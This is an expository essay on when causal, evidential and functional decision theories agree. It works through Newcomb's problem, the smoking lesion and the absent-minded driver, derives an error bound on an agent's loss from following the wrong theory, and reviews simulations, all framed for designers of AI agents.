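If two decision theories give the same advice in every situation an agent will meet, the designer doesn't need to know which is right, because the agent will act the same way under either. For several classes of situation, theorists have worked out exactly when the theories agree. Theories that agree can still both be wrong. In one case below, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend an act that costs the agent most of a million dollars.

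### When dominance is safe

One act dominates another if it does better in every possible state of the world. Choosing the dominant act can be a bad mistake when the choice affects which state occurs. Suppose a driver is deciding whether to pay $200 to replace her worn brakes. Whether or not she crashes this year, she will have $200 more if she doesn't pay, so not paying dominates. But new brakes make a crash less likely, so it doesn't follow that she should keep the old ones.

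Dominance is sound when the states don't depend on the act. If each state s has the same probability whichever act the agent takes, the difference between acts a and b is

EU(a) − EU(b) = Σ P(s) · (U(a, s) − U(b, s))

When a dominates b, every bracket is positive, so a wins whatever the probabilities are.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), only causal dependence between the agent's choice and the state of the world matters, while under evidential decision theory (EDT) a correlation is enough. Where there is neither, the two theories must give the same advice. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) illustrates this by removing the predictor from Newcomb's problem. The opaque box is still either empty or full, but nothing links its contents to the agent's choice, so both theories recommend taking both boxes.

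Most AI research assumes that an agent affects its environment only through its acts, and that the environment contains no other information about the agent. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) call this assumption dualism in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. They consider it accurate for a program that plays chess or go. It is often false for a machine that is part of the world, where people can inspect or copy it.

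### Back-door paths

Let s now stand for a hidden state, something the agent can't see that may influence both its act and the outcome. In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, slightly adapted, the two theories use these probabilities:

EDT: P(o | a) = Σ P(o | s, a) · P(s | a)

CDT: P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | s, a) · P(s)

Evidential and causal decision theory differ only in that an evidential agent updates its belief about the hidden state s on its own act a. If P(s | a) = P(s) for every state and act, then P(o | a) = P(o | do(a)) for every outcome o, and both theories assign each act the same expected utility.

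Judea Pearl's causal diagrams can show whether P(o | a) = P(o | do(a)). In these diagrams, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. A back-door path is a route from the act to the outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the act. Such a path can make the act and the outcome correlate even if the act has no effect on the outcome. Observing a common cause on the path closes it, and so does observing a link in a causal chain. But where two arrows on the path point into the same variable, the path is closed until someone observes that variable or one of its effects. If no back-door path is open, given what the agent observed before acting, the equality holds.

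The standard example is the smoking lesion, an imaginary world in which smoking doesn't cause cancer but a genetic lesion tends to cause both. The alignment wiki entry *Smoking Lesion* calls the case needlessly confusing and recommends a version with the same structure that uses a parasite, toxoplasma. Everitt and colleagues use that version, in which the parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and an agent has to decide whether to pet a kitten. Here are invented numbers for the smoking version, in a population of 1,000.

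| | Smokers | Smokers with cancer | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion (500 people) | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| No lesion (500 people) | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 20 (5%) |
| Everyone | 500 | 125 (25%) | 500 | 50 (10%) |

Smoking makes no difference to the cancer rate within either of the first two rows, but in the whole population smokers get cancer two and a half times as often as non-smokers. Sjölander (2026) points out in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that statisticians call this confounding.

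Suppose the pleasure of smoking has a value of 5 and cancer has a value of −100. An evidential agent who knows only that 25% of smokers and 10% of abstainers get cancer values smoking at 5 − 25 = −20 and abstaining at −10, so she abstains. A causal agent uses the overall cancer rate of 17.5% for both acts. He values smoking at 5 − 17.5 = −12.5 and abstaining at −17.5, so he smokes.

In the smoking lesion problem, the open back-door path runs from smoking back to the lesion and then to cancer, and a genetic test closes it. Under both evidential and causal decision theory, a carrier who knows her status values smoking at −25 and abstaining at −30, while a non-carrier who knows hers values them at 0 and −5, so both smoke. More generally, an agent that observes every direct cause of its own act has closed every back-door path, because every such path begins at one of those causes.

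Equal probabilities are sufficient for agreement but not necessary. If smoking were worth 20, an evidential agent without the test would value smoking at −5 and abstaining at −10, so she would smoke, as a causal agent would. The two theories would still assign different values to each act, but they would rank the acts the same way.

Observing more does not always bring the theories closer together. XOR blackmail, the case of the termites and the honest letter-writer, is a counterexample. Before any letter comes, whether the householder would pay is independent of whether she has termites. But the letter depends on both, so reading it makes them correlated, and the evidential agent therefore pays while the causal agent refuses.

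### An agent that knows its own motives

In the smoking lesion problem, it is unclear how the lesion could make anyone smoke if everyone simply calculated expected utilities and acted on the result. Sjölander notes that if the lesion affects neither people's decision theory nor their picture of the world, it can influence smoking only among people who follow neither EDT nor CDT. Ellery Eells's tickle defence, which Yudkowsky and Soares rejected as a repair for XOR blackmail, relies on the related idea that a hidden cause can influence a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires. Once she knows those, her choice gives her no further evidence about the cause.

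Suppose, for example, that the lesion influences smoking only by producing a craving. Seven in eight carriers have the craving, as do one in eight non-carriers. Nine in ten people with the craving smoke, and one in ten people without it do. These figures reproduce the table above. Someone who notices that she has the craving has about a 27% risk of cancer whether or not she goes on to smoke. Under EDT, smoking is therefore worth about −22 and abstaining about −27, so she smokes, just as a causal agent would.

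Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, gives the general argument in a few lines. Let T describe the agent's beliefs and desires and let C be the hidden cause. If C works only through T, then

P(a | T, C) = P(a | T, not C)

Independence is symmetric, so once the agent knows T, her act carries no information about C or about anything else that C causes. The defence is named after a story in which the agent feels a tickle in her little finger whenever the million is in the box. Real agents seldom feel such a tickle, so Eells relied on T itself, the "metatickle", which he thought a sophisticated agent would always have.

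By the same argument, an evidential agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Eells wanted that result, but someone who prefers EDT because its followers get the million will see it as a loss.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms doubted that deliberation would bring the agent to the point where the theories agree. He modelled it as a gradual process in which she becomes more confident that she will choose whichever act currently looks better. In Newcomb's problem with the usual sums, one-boxing looks better as long as it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001, because 0.001 × $1,000,000 is the $1,000 she gives up. So she becomes more confident that she will take one box. As her confidence grows, her choice gives her less evidence about whether the million is there, and the difference in probability shrinks. When it reaches 0.001, the two acts look equally good and she stops,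 nearly certain that she will take one box but not fully decided.

Huttegger argues that an evidential decision theorist facing Newcomb's problem has no reason to stop deliberating when the two options tie. If her act still correlates with the contents of the opaque box, she can keep thinking about her own inclinations. His model assumes that this reflection keeps shrinking the correlation. Once the probability that the box is full differs by less than 0.001 between one-boxing and two-boxing, two-boxing starts to look better, and she ends up certain that she will take both boxes. But Huttegger accepts that reflection may not keep shrinking the correlation, since an agent may believe that hidden factors influence her choices or that someone else understands how she decides better than she does.

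In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Abram Demski of MIRI proposes a test for Newcomb's problem based on whether the predictor knows the agent's act better than the agent does. If it does, the correlation between act and prediction survives, and an evidential agent takes one box. Otherwise, the agent's own knowledge removes the correlation, and she learns to take both.

Rival decision theories can disagree even when an agent is nearly certain of her own choice. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem is 99% sure that she will take both boxes, and the predictor is never wrong. If she took one box after all, the predictor would have foreseen it, so one-boxing is still perfect evidence of a million. Whether the theories agree depends on whether the predictor foresees the choices that would surprise her.

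The defence also fails for agents who don't always do what they decide to do. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* considers a prisoner who might slip when carrying out his choice. If his slips correlate with the other prisoner's, even full knowledge of his beliefs and desires won't remove the correlation, because the slips don't come from them. Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, identifies a similar weakness in his own argument that CDT and EDT should coincide. The assumption he finds hardest to accept is that when an agent decides to randomise, its randomising controls what it does.

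Even self-knowledge of the right kind doesn't always make the theories agree. In Death in Damascus, Death tells a woman that he is coming for her tomorrow, and he reliably predicts where she will be. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. In Khan's version, survival is worth 10 and fleeing reduces her payoff by 1. A straightforward evidential agent expects to die either way, so she stays and avoids that loss. A causal agent who leans towards either city thinks the other looks safer, and neither choice is ratifiable, meaning that neither still looks best once she expects to make it. On some versions of CDT, she settles on fleeing with a probability a little under one half. Khan added Huttegger's kind of deliberation to EDT and found that the result depends on how self-knowledge gradually removes the correlation, which doesn't matter in Newcomb's problem. Khan also proved a way to tell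 the two kinds of problem apart in advance, for problems with two acts, two states and payoffs structured like these.

David Lewis conceded that a fully rational agent could not face a Newcomb problem, but he thought decision theory should also serve agents who are only partly rational and can't quite tell how strong their own desires are. Huttegger replies that philosophers should compare the best versions of each theory, whether or not anyone can live up to them. That seems reasonable for philosophers, but Lewis's objection applies to a designer because she has to deal with the particular machine she is building.

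### Who else runs the rule

Functional decision theory (FDT) also takes into account what depends on the agent's decision rule. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents this dependence by giving every variable in a causal diagram a second node for the mechanism that sets it. For the agent's act, the mechanism is its decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow leads from the rule to the act, and another leads from the rule, through the predictor's method, to the prediction. A CDT agent intervenes on the act, which cuts the arrow from the rule to the act and leaves the prediction unchanged. An FDT agent intervenes on the rule and maximises E[U | do(rule = r)], so everything that depends on the rule changes with it. The two interventions have the same results if the rule affects the world only through this one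 act, so FDT agrees with CDT when nothing else in the world runs or predicts the agent's decision rule.

Rival decision theories can give the same advice even when an agent has copies or is predicted, because copies and predictions make a difference only if they affect what the agent gets. For example, a thousand copies of a chess program may be playing a thousand separate games. They all run the same procedure, but no copy's move affects another's game, so the best move in a given position is the same for every copy.

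FDT also differs from CDT in being updateless, like UDT, because its formula leaves out the agent's observations. MacDermott and colleagues separate the two differences by listing every combination.

| Theory | Newcomb | Newcomb with both boxes transparent | Prisoner's dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| FDT that uses its observations | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
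| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the second box if she predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. EDT and CDT agree here because the agent can see the money, which closes the back-door path between the choice and the box's contents. Both recommend taking both boxes. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, agents who follow this advice average $11,000, far less than the $990,010 that agents would average if they had bound themselves to leave the $1,000 behind whenever the second box was full.

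In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, updateless CDT and FDT differ on what counts as an effect. Updateless CDT counts only physical effects, and changing the agent's rule has no physical effect on its copy's rule, because both come from the same source code. An FDT agent treats the copy's rule as a logical consequence of its own. Nobody knows how an FDT agent would find out what depends on its rule, so MacDermott and colleagues suggest updateless EDT, which needs only ordinary correlations, as a probable substitute.

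Sjölander arrives at a similar condition from the point of view of a policy-maker who could make a whole population follow one theory. The measure of success is the average utility that would result. If everyone's model of the relevant facts is correct, and a person's theory affects her utility only through the act it leads to, then CDT does at least as well as EDT. Newcomb's problem breaks the second assumption, since the predictor may respond to the theory itself. Let Δ be how much likelier she is to predict two-boxing if the agent follows CDT and not EDT, let x be the small prize and let z be the large one. When she is accurate enough for evidential agents to take one box, CDT does better exactly when

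Δ < x/z

With the usual sums, that means Δ is below 0.001. Both sides in the Newcomb dispute can accept this inequality, and a designer could in principle estimate Δ.

Sjölander also proposes a "personal decision theory", under which an agent maximises its own expected utility rather than the average for people in its position, and proves it optimal under the same two assumptions. The proof is less impressive than it sounds, because having a correct model for this theory means knowing exactly how much utility each act would bring the agent. Hardly any rule could do better than one that uses this knowledge, and an agent that had it would have little need of decision theory.

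### Choosing acts and choosing policies

An updateless agent chooses a whole policy in advance, while most agents choose one act at a time. For an agent that makes one observation e and then acts, the value of a policy π is

EU(π) = Σ P(e) · EU(π(e) | e)

If each term in a policy's expected utility depends only on what the agent does at one observation, the agent can maximise the terms one by one, and the best acts together make up the best policy. With several decisions in a row, the same argument works backwards from the last one if the agent has perfect recall, meaning that it never forgets what it knew or did. The argument also requires that nobody reacts to the policy itself. This condition fails in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the chance of seeing a full box depends on what the agent would do if it saw one.

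The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein gave the best-known example of what happens without perfect recall, the absent-minded driver. He is on a motorway with two exits that look identical, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. Since he can't tell the exits apart, his policy is a single number p, the probability of driving on at any exit. He gets 4 with probability p(1 − p) and 1 with probability p², so his expected payoff is

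4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The driver's expected payoff is greatest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Without randomising, the best he can do is drive on both times, for a payoff of 1.

Now he arrives at an exit and thinks again. Under his plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so he puts the chance that this is the first at 3/5. If he supposes that any new p will apply at both exits, his expected payoff is

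(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p)

which is greatest at p = 1/3. He has learned nothing since he set out, yet he wants to change his plan, and the change would cut his true expected payoff from 4/3 to 1.

There are two consistent ways to avoid this. Robert Aumann and his co-authors argued, as *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) reports, that the driver can't choose at both exits at once, so he should treat his behaviour at the other exit as fixed at p = 2/3. Driving on is then worth (3/5) · 2 + (2/5) · 1 = 1.6, leaving is worth (2/5) · 4 = 1.6, and he has no reason to depart from the plan. Alternatively, he can treat his choice as covering both exits but not count the exits as separate pieces of evidence. He was bound to reach an exit, so reaching one gives him no new information, and his payoff is again 4p − 3p². The first way suits a causal agent and the second suits an evidential one.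 The driver went wrong by combining the beliefs of the first with the choice of the second. A designer who picks a decision rule for a forgetful agent therefore also has to pick a matching rule for its beliefs.

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) study both pairings in general in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. The best policy is always stable under each pairing, but other policies can be stable too. The two pairings coincide when the agent is forgetful but not absent-minded, that is, when it never faces the same unrecognisable decision twice in one run of events. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) has an example in which an agent decides twice and does best by going right both times. If it expects to go left at the second decision, it does best to go left at the first, so it settles on left both times. This remains true however large the prize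 for going right, so there is no limit to how much the agent can lose. The designer also can't always compute the best policy in reasonable time. This is possible with perfect recall, but without it the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

Tewolde and colleagues give several reasons why even a computer with plenty of memory can't ignore all this. Privacy rules may forbid a driving assistant to store anything about the human driver it is judging. Many instances of one program may run in different places without sharing information. Somebody may also run the program in a simulation to see whether it can be trusted, and the real instance won't remember the simulation.

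The last reason connects the driver to Newcomb's problem. If a predictor works by simulating the agent, then an agent looking at the two boxes can't tell whether it is real or simulated. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, calculate that a causal agent who gives each possibility a probability of one half should value one-boxing $499,500 above two-boxing, because one-boxing in the simulation causes the box to be full. More generally, they find that when the behaviour of the rest of the world varies smoothly with the agent's policy, the policy that is best to choose in advance is among those a causal agent may follow. In some cases where that behaviour changes abruptly, no reasonable set of beliefs about where the agent is would make CDT permit the best policy.

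EDT also has two versions when an agent makes a sequence of decisions. Everitt and colleagues let the agent treat either its next act (act-by-act EDT) or its whole future policy (policy-based EDT) as evidence. In their example, an agent may have the parasite, may later meet a kitten, and can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. The policy-based agent notes that it would not pet a kitten, concludes that it is probably healthy and skips the doctor, while the act-by-act agent goes. CDT has only one sequential version because causal agents don't treat their own acts as evidence. That version agrees with act-by-act EDT whenever there is only one possible hidden state, but policy-based EDT may still differ from both.

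### Checking the conditions from the inside

Scott Garrabrant, also of MIRI, doubts that real agents can meet these conditions. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, he describes CDT as an uglier theory that gives the same answers as EDT in ideal conditions. He calls EDT "obviously philosophically correct", at least for an ideal reasoner that chooses policies. But he argues that conditions are never ideal for a real agent, because it is part of the world it reasons about and too small to model all of it, and that pretending otherwise can lead to catastrophe. He thinks CDT is closer to having a structure that can handle this. Demski calls it a paradox that the right theory for ideal agents can be bad advice for real ones, and hopes that better concepts will dissolve it.

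An agent can easily check whether P(s | a) = P(s) in its own model, but an agent that has never thought of a predictor will find that the equation holds. Observed data may not help either. Everitt and colleagues show that a modeller can move uncertainty from the hidden state into ordinary chance without changing the probability of anything the agent could observe. This change can alter how a causal agent acts, but not how an evidential agent acts. Two engineers could therefore fit the same data equally well and build causal agents that act differently, and there is no general principle for deciding whose causal diagram is correct.

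If an agent experiments by tossing a coin to choose an act, the usual influences on its choices don't affect that one, so any remaining correlation between act and outcome must be causal. As MacDermott and colleagues note, this requires that no predictor can foresee the assignment. A predictor who can tell when the agent is experimenting may also behave differently at other times.

Self-knowledge is harder to test. An agent can forecast each of its choices and count how often it is right, but the tickle defence depends on what other people know, which that count doesn't measure. Perfect self-knowledge would also cause a problem, because an evidential agent can compute P(o | a) only if it gives the action a some probability above zero. Everitt and colleagues therefore require their agents always to remain a little unsure what they will do.

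A designer is better placed than the agent to detect problems with copies and memory. The absent-minded driver can't discover at the exit that he is absent-minded, but someone with his route and a diagram could. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) gives a simple test, which is to check whether any decision rule in the diagram has arrows to more than one decision. A designer knows what her system stores and how many instances she is running, so she can apply the test before she releases it, though not to copies and simulations that other people run without telling her.

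## How much a wrong decision theory costs, and how often

Causal and evidential decision theory recommend the same act when an agent's act is no evidence about anything it doesn't cause. In practice the act will often be slight evidence about such things, so a designer needs to know how much the agent could then lose by using the wrong theory. A few lines of algebra give an upper limit on that loss, much as a series expansion gives a limit on the error in Newton's mechanics.

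### An error bound

To evaluate an act a, evidential decision theory (EDT) weights the utility of each outcome o by P(o | a), and causal decision theory (CDT) weights it by P(o | do(a)). Let δ(a) be the greatest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event. If the probability of a crash is 30% under one and 34% under the other, and no other event's probability differs by more, δ(a) is 0.04. Let R be the utility of the best possible outcome minus the utility of the worst.

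Write V_E(a) and V_C(a) for the act's expected utility under EDT and CDT. Then

V_E(a) − V_C(a) = Σ [P(o | a) − P(o | do(a))] · U(o)

Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so getting from one to the other means moving some probability between outcomes. The amount to move is δ(a). Moving all of it from the worst outcome to the best would change the expected utility by δ(a)R, and no other move would change it by more. So

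|V_E(a) − V_C(a)| ≤ δ(a)R

Now suppose a CDT agent picks a, although b has the higher expected utility under EDT. By EDT's measure, the agent loses

V_E(b) − V_E(a) = [V_E(b) − V_C(b)] + [V_C(b) − V_C(a)] + [V_C(a) − V_E(a)]

The first bracket is at most δ(b)R and the last is at most δ(a)R. The middle one can't be positive, because the agent picked a. Therefore

loss ≤ (δ(a) + δ(b))R

The same bound applies to an EDT agent that picks b, if we measure its loss by CDT. Moving the middle bracket to the other side of the equation shows that even the sum of the two losses can't exceed the bound. A designer can therefore use it without first deciding which theory is right. The bound is no help if utilities are unbounded, since R is then infinite, or if an opponent can make δ as large as they like.

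The smoking lesion problem can be used to test the bound. With the figures used earlier, CDT and EDT differ by 0.075 in the chance of cancer they assign given either act, and utilities run from −100 to 5. The bound is therefore 2 × 0.075 × 105 = 15.75. The causal agent, who smokes, loses 10 by EDT's measure, and the evidential agent, who abstains, loses 5 by CDT's, so both losses are within the bound.

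### Newcomb's problem in numbers

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right with probability p, whichever choice the agent makes. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One-boxing leads by

(2p − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000

which is positive once p exceeds 0.5005.

To find the bound, let q be the CDT agent's probability that the opaque box is full, which is the same for both acts. Under EDT, the probability is p if the agent takes one box and 1 − p if it takes two. Since q is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, its distances from those two values add up to 2p − 1. The best outcome pays $1,001,000 and the worst pays nothing, so multiplying 2p − 1 by the difference gives a bound of (2p − 1) × $1,001,000.

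| Predictor's accuracy | What a two-boxer loses, by EDT's measure | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0 | $0 |
| 50.1% | $1,000 | $2,002 |
| 51% | $19,000 | $20,020 |
| 60% | $199,000 | $200,200 |
| 99% | $979,000 | $980,980 |

EDT's advice switches abruptly from two boxes to one as the predictor's accuracy rises, but the loss grows gradually. At an accuracy of 50.04%, EDT favours two boxes by $200, and at 50.06% it favours one box by $200. The loss disappears as the predictor approaches chance, without the kind of jump that makes singular limits dangerous in physics.

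The loss from using CDT grows quickly as predictors become more accurate. An owner who can tolerate losing 1% of the range of payoffs can use a CDT agent only against predictors who are right at most 50.5% of the time. By comparison, Newton's formula for kinetic energy is accurate to within 1% up to 34,000 km/s, which is faster than anything an engineer is likely to build.

Small losses also add up. In Newcomb's problem, against a predictor who is right 50.1% of the time, a two-boxing program makes on average $1,000 less per game than a one-boxing program, or a billion dollars less over a million games. A designer should therefore decide how much loss to tolerate across all the decisions she expects the agent and its copies to make.

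An agent can estimate the parameter from records. In Newcomb's problem, δ(a) + δ(b) is the share of one-boxers who found the box full minus the share of two-boxers who did. But the agent may differ from the people in the records. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, makes it a condition of the problem that nothing the agent knows about herself, including how her deliberation is going, should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy. An agent who knows her own motives well may have a much smaller δ than an estimate from the records, for the reason Eells gave in the tickle defence.

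The bound can also mislead if she applies it too late. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) works through Derek Parfit's case of a hitchhiker stranded in the desert. A driver will rescue the hitchhiker if he believes her promise to pay him $1,000 in town, and he judges correctly 70% of the time whether she is lying. The hitchhiker values dying in the desert at −$1,000,000. Once the hitchhiker is in town, δ is zero, as it is when an agent can see into both of Newcomb's boxes, and CDT and EDT both tell her to keep the money. But before the driver decides, a hitchhiker disposed to keep the money has an expected payoff of −$700,000, compared with −$300,700 for one disposed to pay.

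The remedy is to calculate δ for whole policies, before the agent has observed anything. In one set of probabilities the driver's judgement varies with the policy, and in the other it is fixed. The differences between the two sets add up to 0.4 across both policies, so the bound is $400,000, just above the true gap of $399,300.

### Whose loss is it?

A defender of CDT will object to the word "loss", since on Joyce's view the million was never available to the two-boxer. Judging her choice by its evidential expected utility assumes that this is the right standard, which is what CDT's defenders dispute.

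Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, traces the disagreement to the design of an imaginary experiment. A pharmacist tests a drug by varying the treatment and holding everything else fixed. An experimenter could likewise vary the act in Newcomb's problem while holding the prediction fixed, in which case taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. The experimenter could instead vary the decision theory that people follow and let the predictor respond, in which case people whose theory recommends one box tend to get the million. Both experiments measure causal effects, so Greene thinks that someone with broadly causal views can still favour one-boxing.

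For a designer, the relevant experiment is the one that varies the theory, because the theory is what she chooses. Even CDT favours installing a one-boxer if the predictor examines the program after it is installed. With a predictor that is 60% accurate, the one-boxer's expected payoff is $199,000 higher.

This doesn't mean the designer should always measure loss as EDT does. Greene points out that in the smoking lesion neither a person's act nor her decision theory has any effect on the lesion, so a designer who installs a rule that abstains gives up the pleasure of smoking without preventing any cancer. In each case she has to ask whether a different program would have changed whatever correlates with the act. It would have changed the predictor's prediction but not the lesion. If she can't tell, she can still use the bound, which covers both measures.

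Schwarz notes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that FDT's supporters would settle the dispute by asking which theory wins. Soares takes this line in *An introduction to Newcomblike problems*, where he writes that someone who cares about succeeding, and not about an old definition of reasonableness, shouldn't use CDT in these problems. But he grants that no way of choosing wins everywhere. In one game he describes, everyone submits a program that presses a green or a blue button, and the host pays $10 to each player whose program presses the opposite button from yours. You can't win this game, though many other people can. Soares doesn't count this against your decision theory, since the host is targeting you.

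Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, argue that "winning" offers very little guidance however it is defined. If it means never accepting a sure loss, a great many rules qualify, including rules for agents without precise probabilities. If it means doing well in the long run, the relevant theorems assume endless chances to try again, and some mistakes are final. If it means having done well so far, a good record is a reason for confidence only if whatever produced it is still at work, and judging that takes other principles, such as a preference for simple explanations. If it means giving the answers that seemed right beforehand, the theory's supporters are relying on intuition rather than performance.

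This seems right as an argument about rationality. A designer has an easier task, since she can choose a measure, such as her client's money, and state it. But the argument still partly applies to her, because to compare two rules by that measure she has to weight each kind of situation by how likely the agent is to meet it. Test results alone won't give her those weights for a world that may change.

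### How often the cases arise

Soares argues in *Newcomblike problems are the norm* (2014) that people constantly leak information about what they are going to do, through their faces, posture and habits, and others act on it. When he worked at Google, he sometimes needed half a dozen team leads to approve a project. He tailored his pitch to what he expected would appeal to each of them, and he regards this as putting the leads in a Newcomb-like situation.

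His worked example is a job interview. A candidate who looks confident gets the job, worth $100,000, however she behaves. A candidate who looks shy gets nothing if she acts timidly, and if she acts boldly the interviewer laughs at her, which is worth −$10. Her demeanour is fixed by the time she is in the room. A causal reasoner will therefore act timidly, because this costs her nothing if she looks confident and saves her $10 if she looks shy. But people who are going to act timidly look shy, so she doesn't get the job.

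Soares assumes for simplicity that a candidate's demeanour always matches their behaviour. If it matched only 60% of the time, a bold candidate would still expect $59,996 and a timid one $40,000.

He grants that in many such situations other people's knowledge doesn't affect the agent's payoffs enough to matter. He also thinks people generally cope well because they care about honour and fairness, so they don't see acting meanly as a gain. A machine wouldn't have these feelings unless someone gave them to it.

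Readers of the essay raised reasonable doubts. One wrote that a person's demeanour when others read it may have little to do with what she does later. A hitchhiker could sincerely promise to pay, then hear a new argument against paying when she gets to town. Another thought that an agent expecting to meet the same people again can treat its reputation as an ordinary delayed effect of its acts, so it may need a better model of its surroundings rather than a new decision theory. In the abstract of a talk, *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, Briggs similarly argues that the puzzle cases are rare and that we can often handle them by changing other parts of the problem description.

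Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, writes that a Newcomb problem with a 90% accurate predictor "never has faced and never will face any real person" (quoted in Neal). *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* (Slezak 2005) reports that Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, eventually stopped regarding Newcomb's problem as a genuine decision problem. Jeffrey compared such problems to Escher's impossible staircase.

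In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz disagrees with Ahmed and describes an experiment that someone could nearly run today. The subject takes a pill that stops her forming memories for a few minutes. The experimenter shows her a clear box containing $10 and an opaque box. He says that he gave her the same pill and the same choice yesterday, and that the opaque box holds $1,000 for her favourite charity if she took only that box then. With these sums, EDT favours taking only the opaque box if she thinks yesterday's choice is more than 50.5% likely to match today's. Schwarz thinks many people would be more than 80% confident that the experimenter was telling the truth if they had watched him do this with others.

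The subject would still face Newcomb's problem if the experimenter were lying, because all that matters is what the subject believes. So when a designer calculates δ from the agent's beliefs, the error bound limits only the loss as the agent sees it. An evidential agent that wrongly believes in a predictor will give up $10 and gain nothing in return.

Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, also thinks that realistic cases are possible. He argues that a predictor with present technology could use statistical patterns in people's behaviour to predict well enough for CDT and EDT to disagree. He expects practical, ethical and financial obstacles to prevent such an experiment, and he thinks that the participants should still take both boxes. But he argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts, and he agrees with Cooper and colleagues that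 even CDT then favours taking one box.

The two camps are partly talking about different things. Ahmed has a very good predictor in mind, while Soares counts any correlation that others act on. What an owner loses depends on the size of the prizes as well as on the correlation. If the small prize is x and the large one is z, one-boxing leads under EDT only when

2p − 1 > x/z

When the prizes in Newcomb's problem are $1,000 and $1,000,000, one-boxing earns more on average than two-boxing if the predictor has almost any skill. If the small prize is half the large one, the predictor has to be right more than 75% of the time. Few choices in ordinary life offer prizes a thousand times apart, so Newcomb-like problems could be very common even if a wrong decision theory rarely loses much in them.

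Voting shows how hard it is to classify a real case. Yudkowsky, in *Newcomblike decision problems*, calls it perhaps the most realistic such problem, because a large electorate probably contains people who resemble the voter and will decide as she does. Neal thinks voting and the prisoner's dilemma are both closer to his own impersonal variant of Newcomb's problem, in which he hopes causal intuitions are clearer. Under the usual assumptions, which leave out most people's actual motives for voting, he concludes that the right choice is to stay at home.

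None of these writers counts how many decision problems are enough like Newcomb's to matter. A reader of *Problems integrating decision theory and inverse reinforcement learning*, a post about inferring people's values from their choices, asked whether anyone had a sense of the number. The reply was that the difficulty in the post would arise even without such problems, which may be true, but it included no estimate.

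### A simulated population

Topper built a simulation to test how well FDT does when agents read each other imperfectly. He starts with 10,000 agents, a third of them defectors (which stand in for CDT), a third unconditional cooperators and a third FDT agents. In each generation the program pairs them at random 100 times for a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, that agent gets 10 and the other gets 1.

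Before each game, every agent receives a signal about its opponent's type that is right 90% of the time. An FDT agent assumes that any other FDT agent with the same signal will make the same choice. It concludes that it should cooperate when the signal indicates another FDT agent, and defect otherwise. After each generation, 1% of the agents reproduce and 1% die, with odds that depend on their winnings. In addition, 0.1% switch to a random type.

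In the first generation, an FDT agent's expected payoff was 6.8 a game, compared with 6.1 for a defector and 3.1 for a cooperator, and FDT took over the population over the course of 750 generations. By Topper's figures, a population of only FDT agents would average 6.7 a game, compared with 4 for a population of defectors.

When he set the signal accuracy to 60% or less, the FDT agents always defected and had no advantage. At about 65%, they eventually came to dominate. His payoffs imply that in the first generation the signal must be right about 71% of the time before cooperating is the better choice, so at 65% FDT agents can't start cooperating until the mix of types has changed. When defectors started with a large majority, FDT still won within 1,500 generations, but only because random switching kept adding FDT agents until there were enough of them to find each other. Without random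 switching, the ratio of defectors to FDT agents stayed at about nine to one.

Topper also had 3,000 agents play the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor that was 99% accurate, and FDT quickly took over. When he drew the prizes and the accuracy at random, FDT took over in three of the first six runs, and the lowest accuracy in those three was 68.9%. By his formula, when the predictor isn't accurate enough for the prizes, FDT agents also take both boxes, so the two types of agent do equally well.

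In Topper's last game, each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess. The population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. Topper admits that his CDT agents are rather shallow here, because they ignore one another when they estimate the average.

Topper presents this as a way to settle a philosophical dispute by experiment, but his design had already settled much of it. Agents reproduce according to the average winnings of their type, so the simulation varies theories rather than acts. A defender of CDT would reject that as a test of rationality. The agents also can't disguise their type, so any agent that cooperated only with those that looked like itself would have done as well as FDT, whatever its reasons. The thresholds are the useful results for a designer, because they show that a moderate ability to read other agents can be enough to put CDT at a disadvantage. They don't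 indicate how often her agent will meet others that can read it, because Topper's agents meet such opponents in every game.

### Many copies of one system

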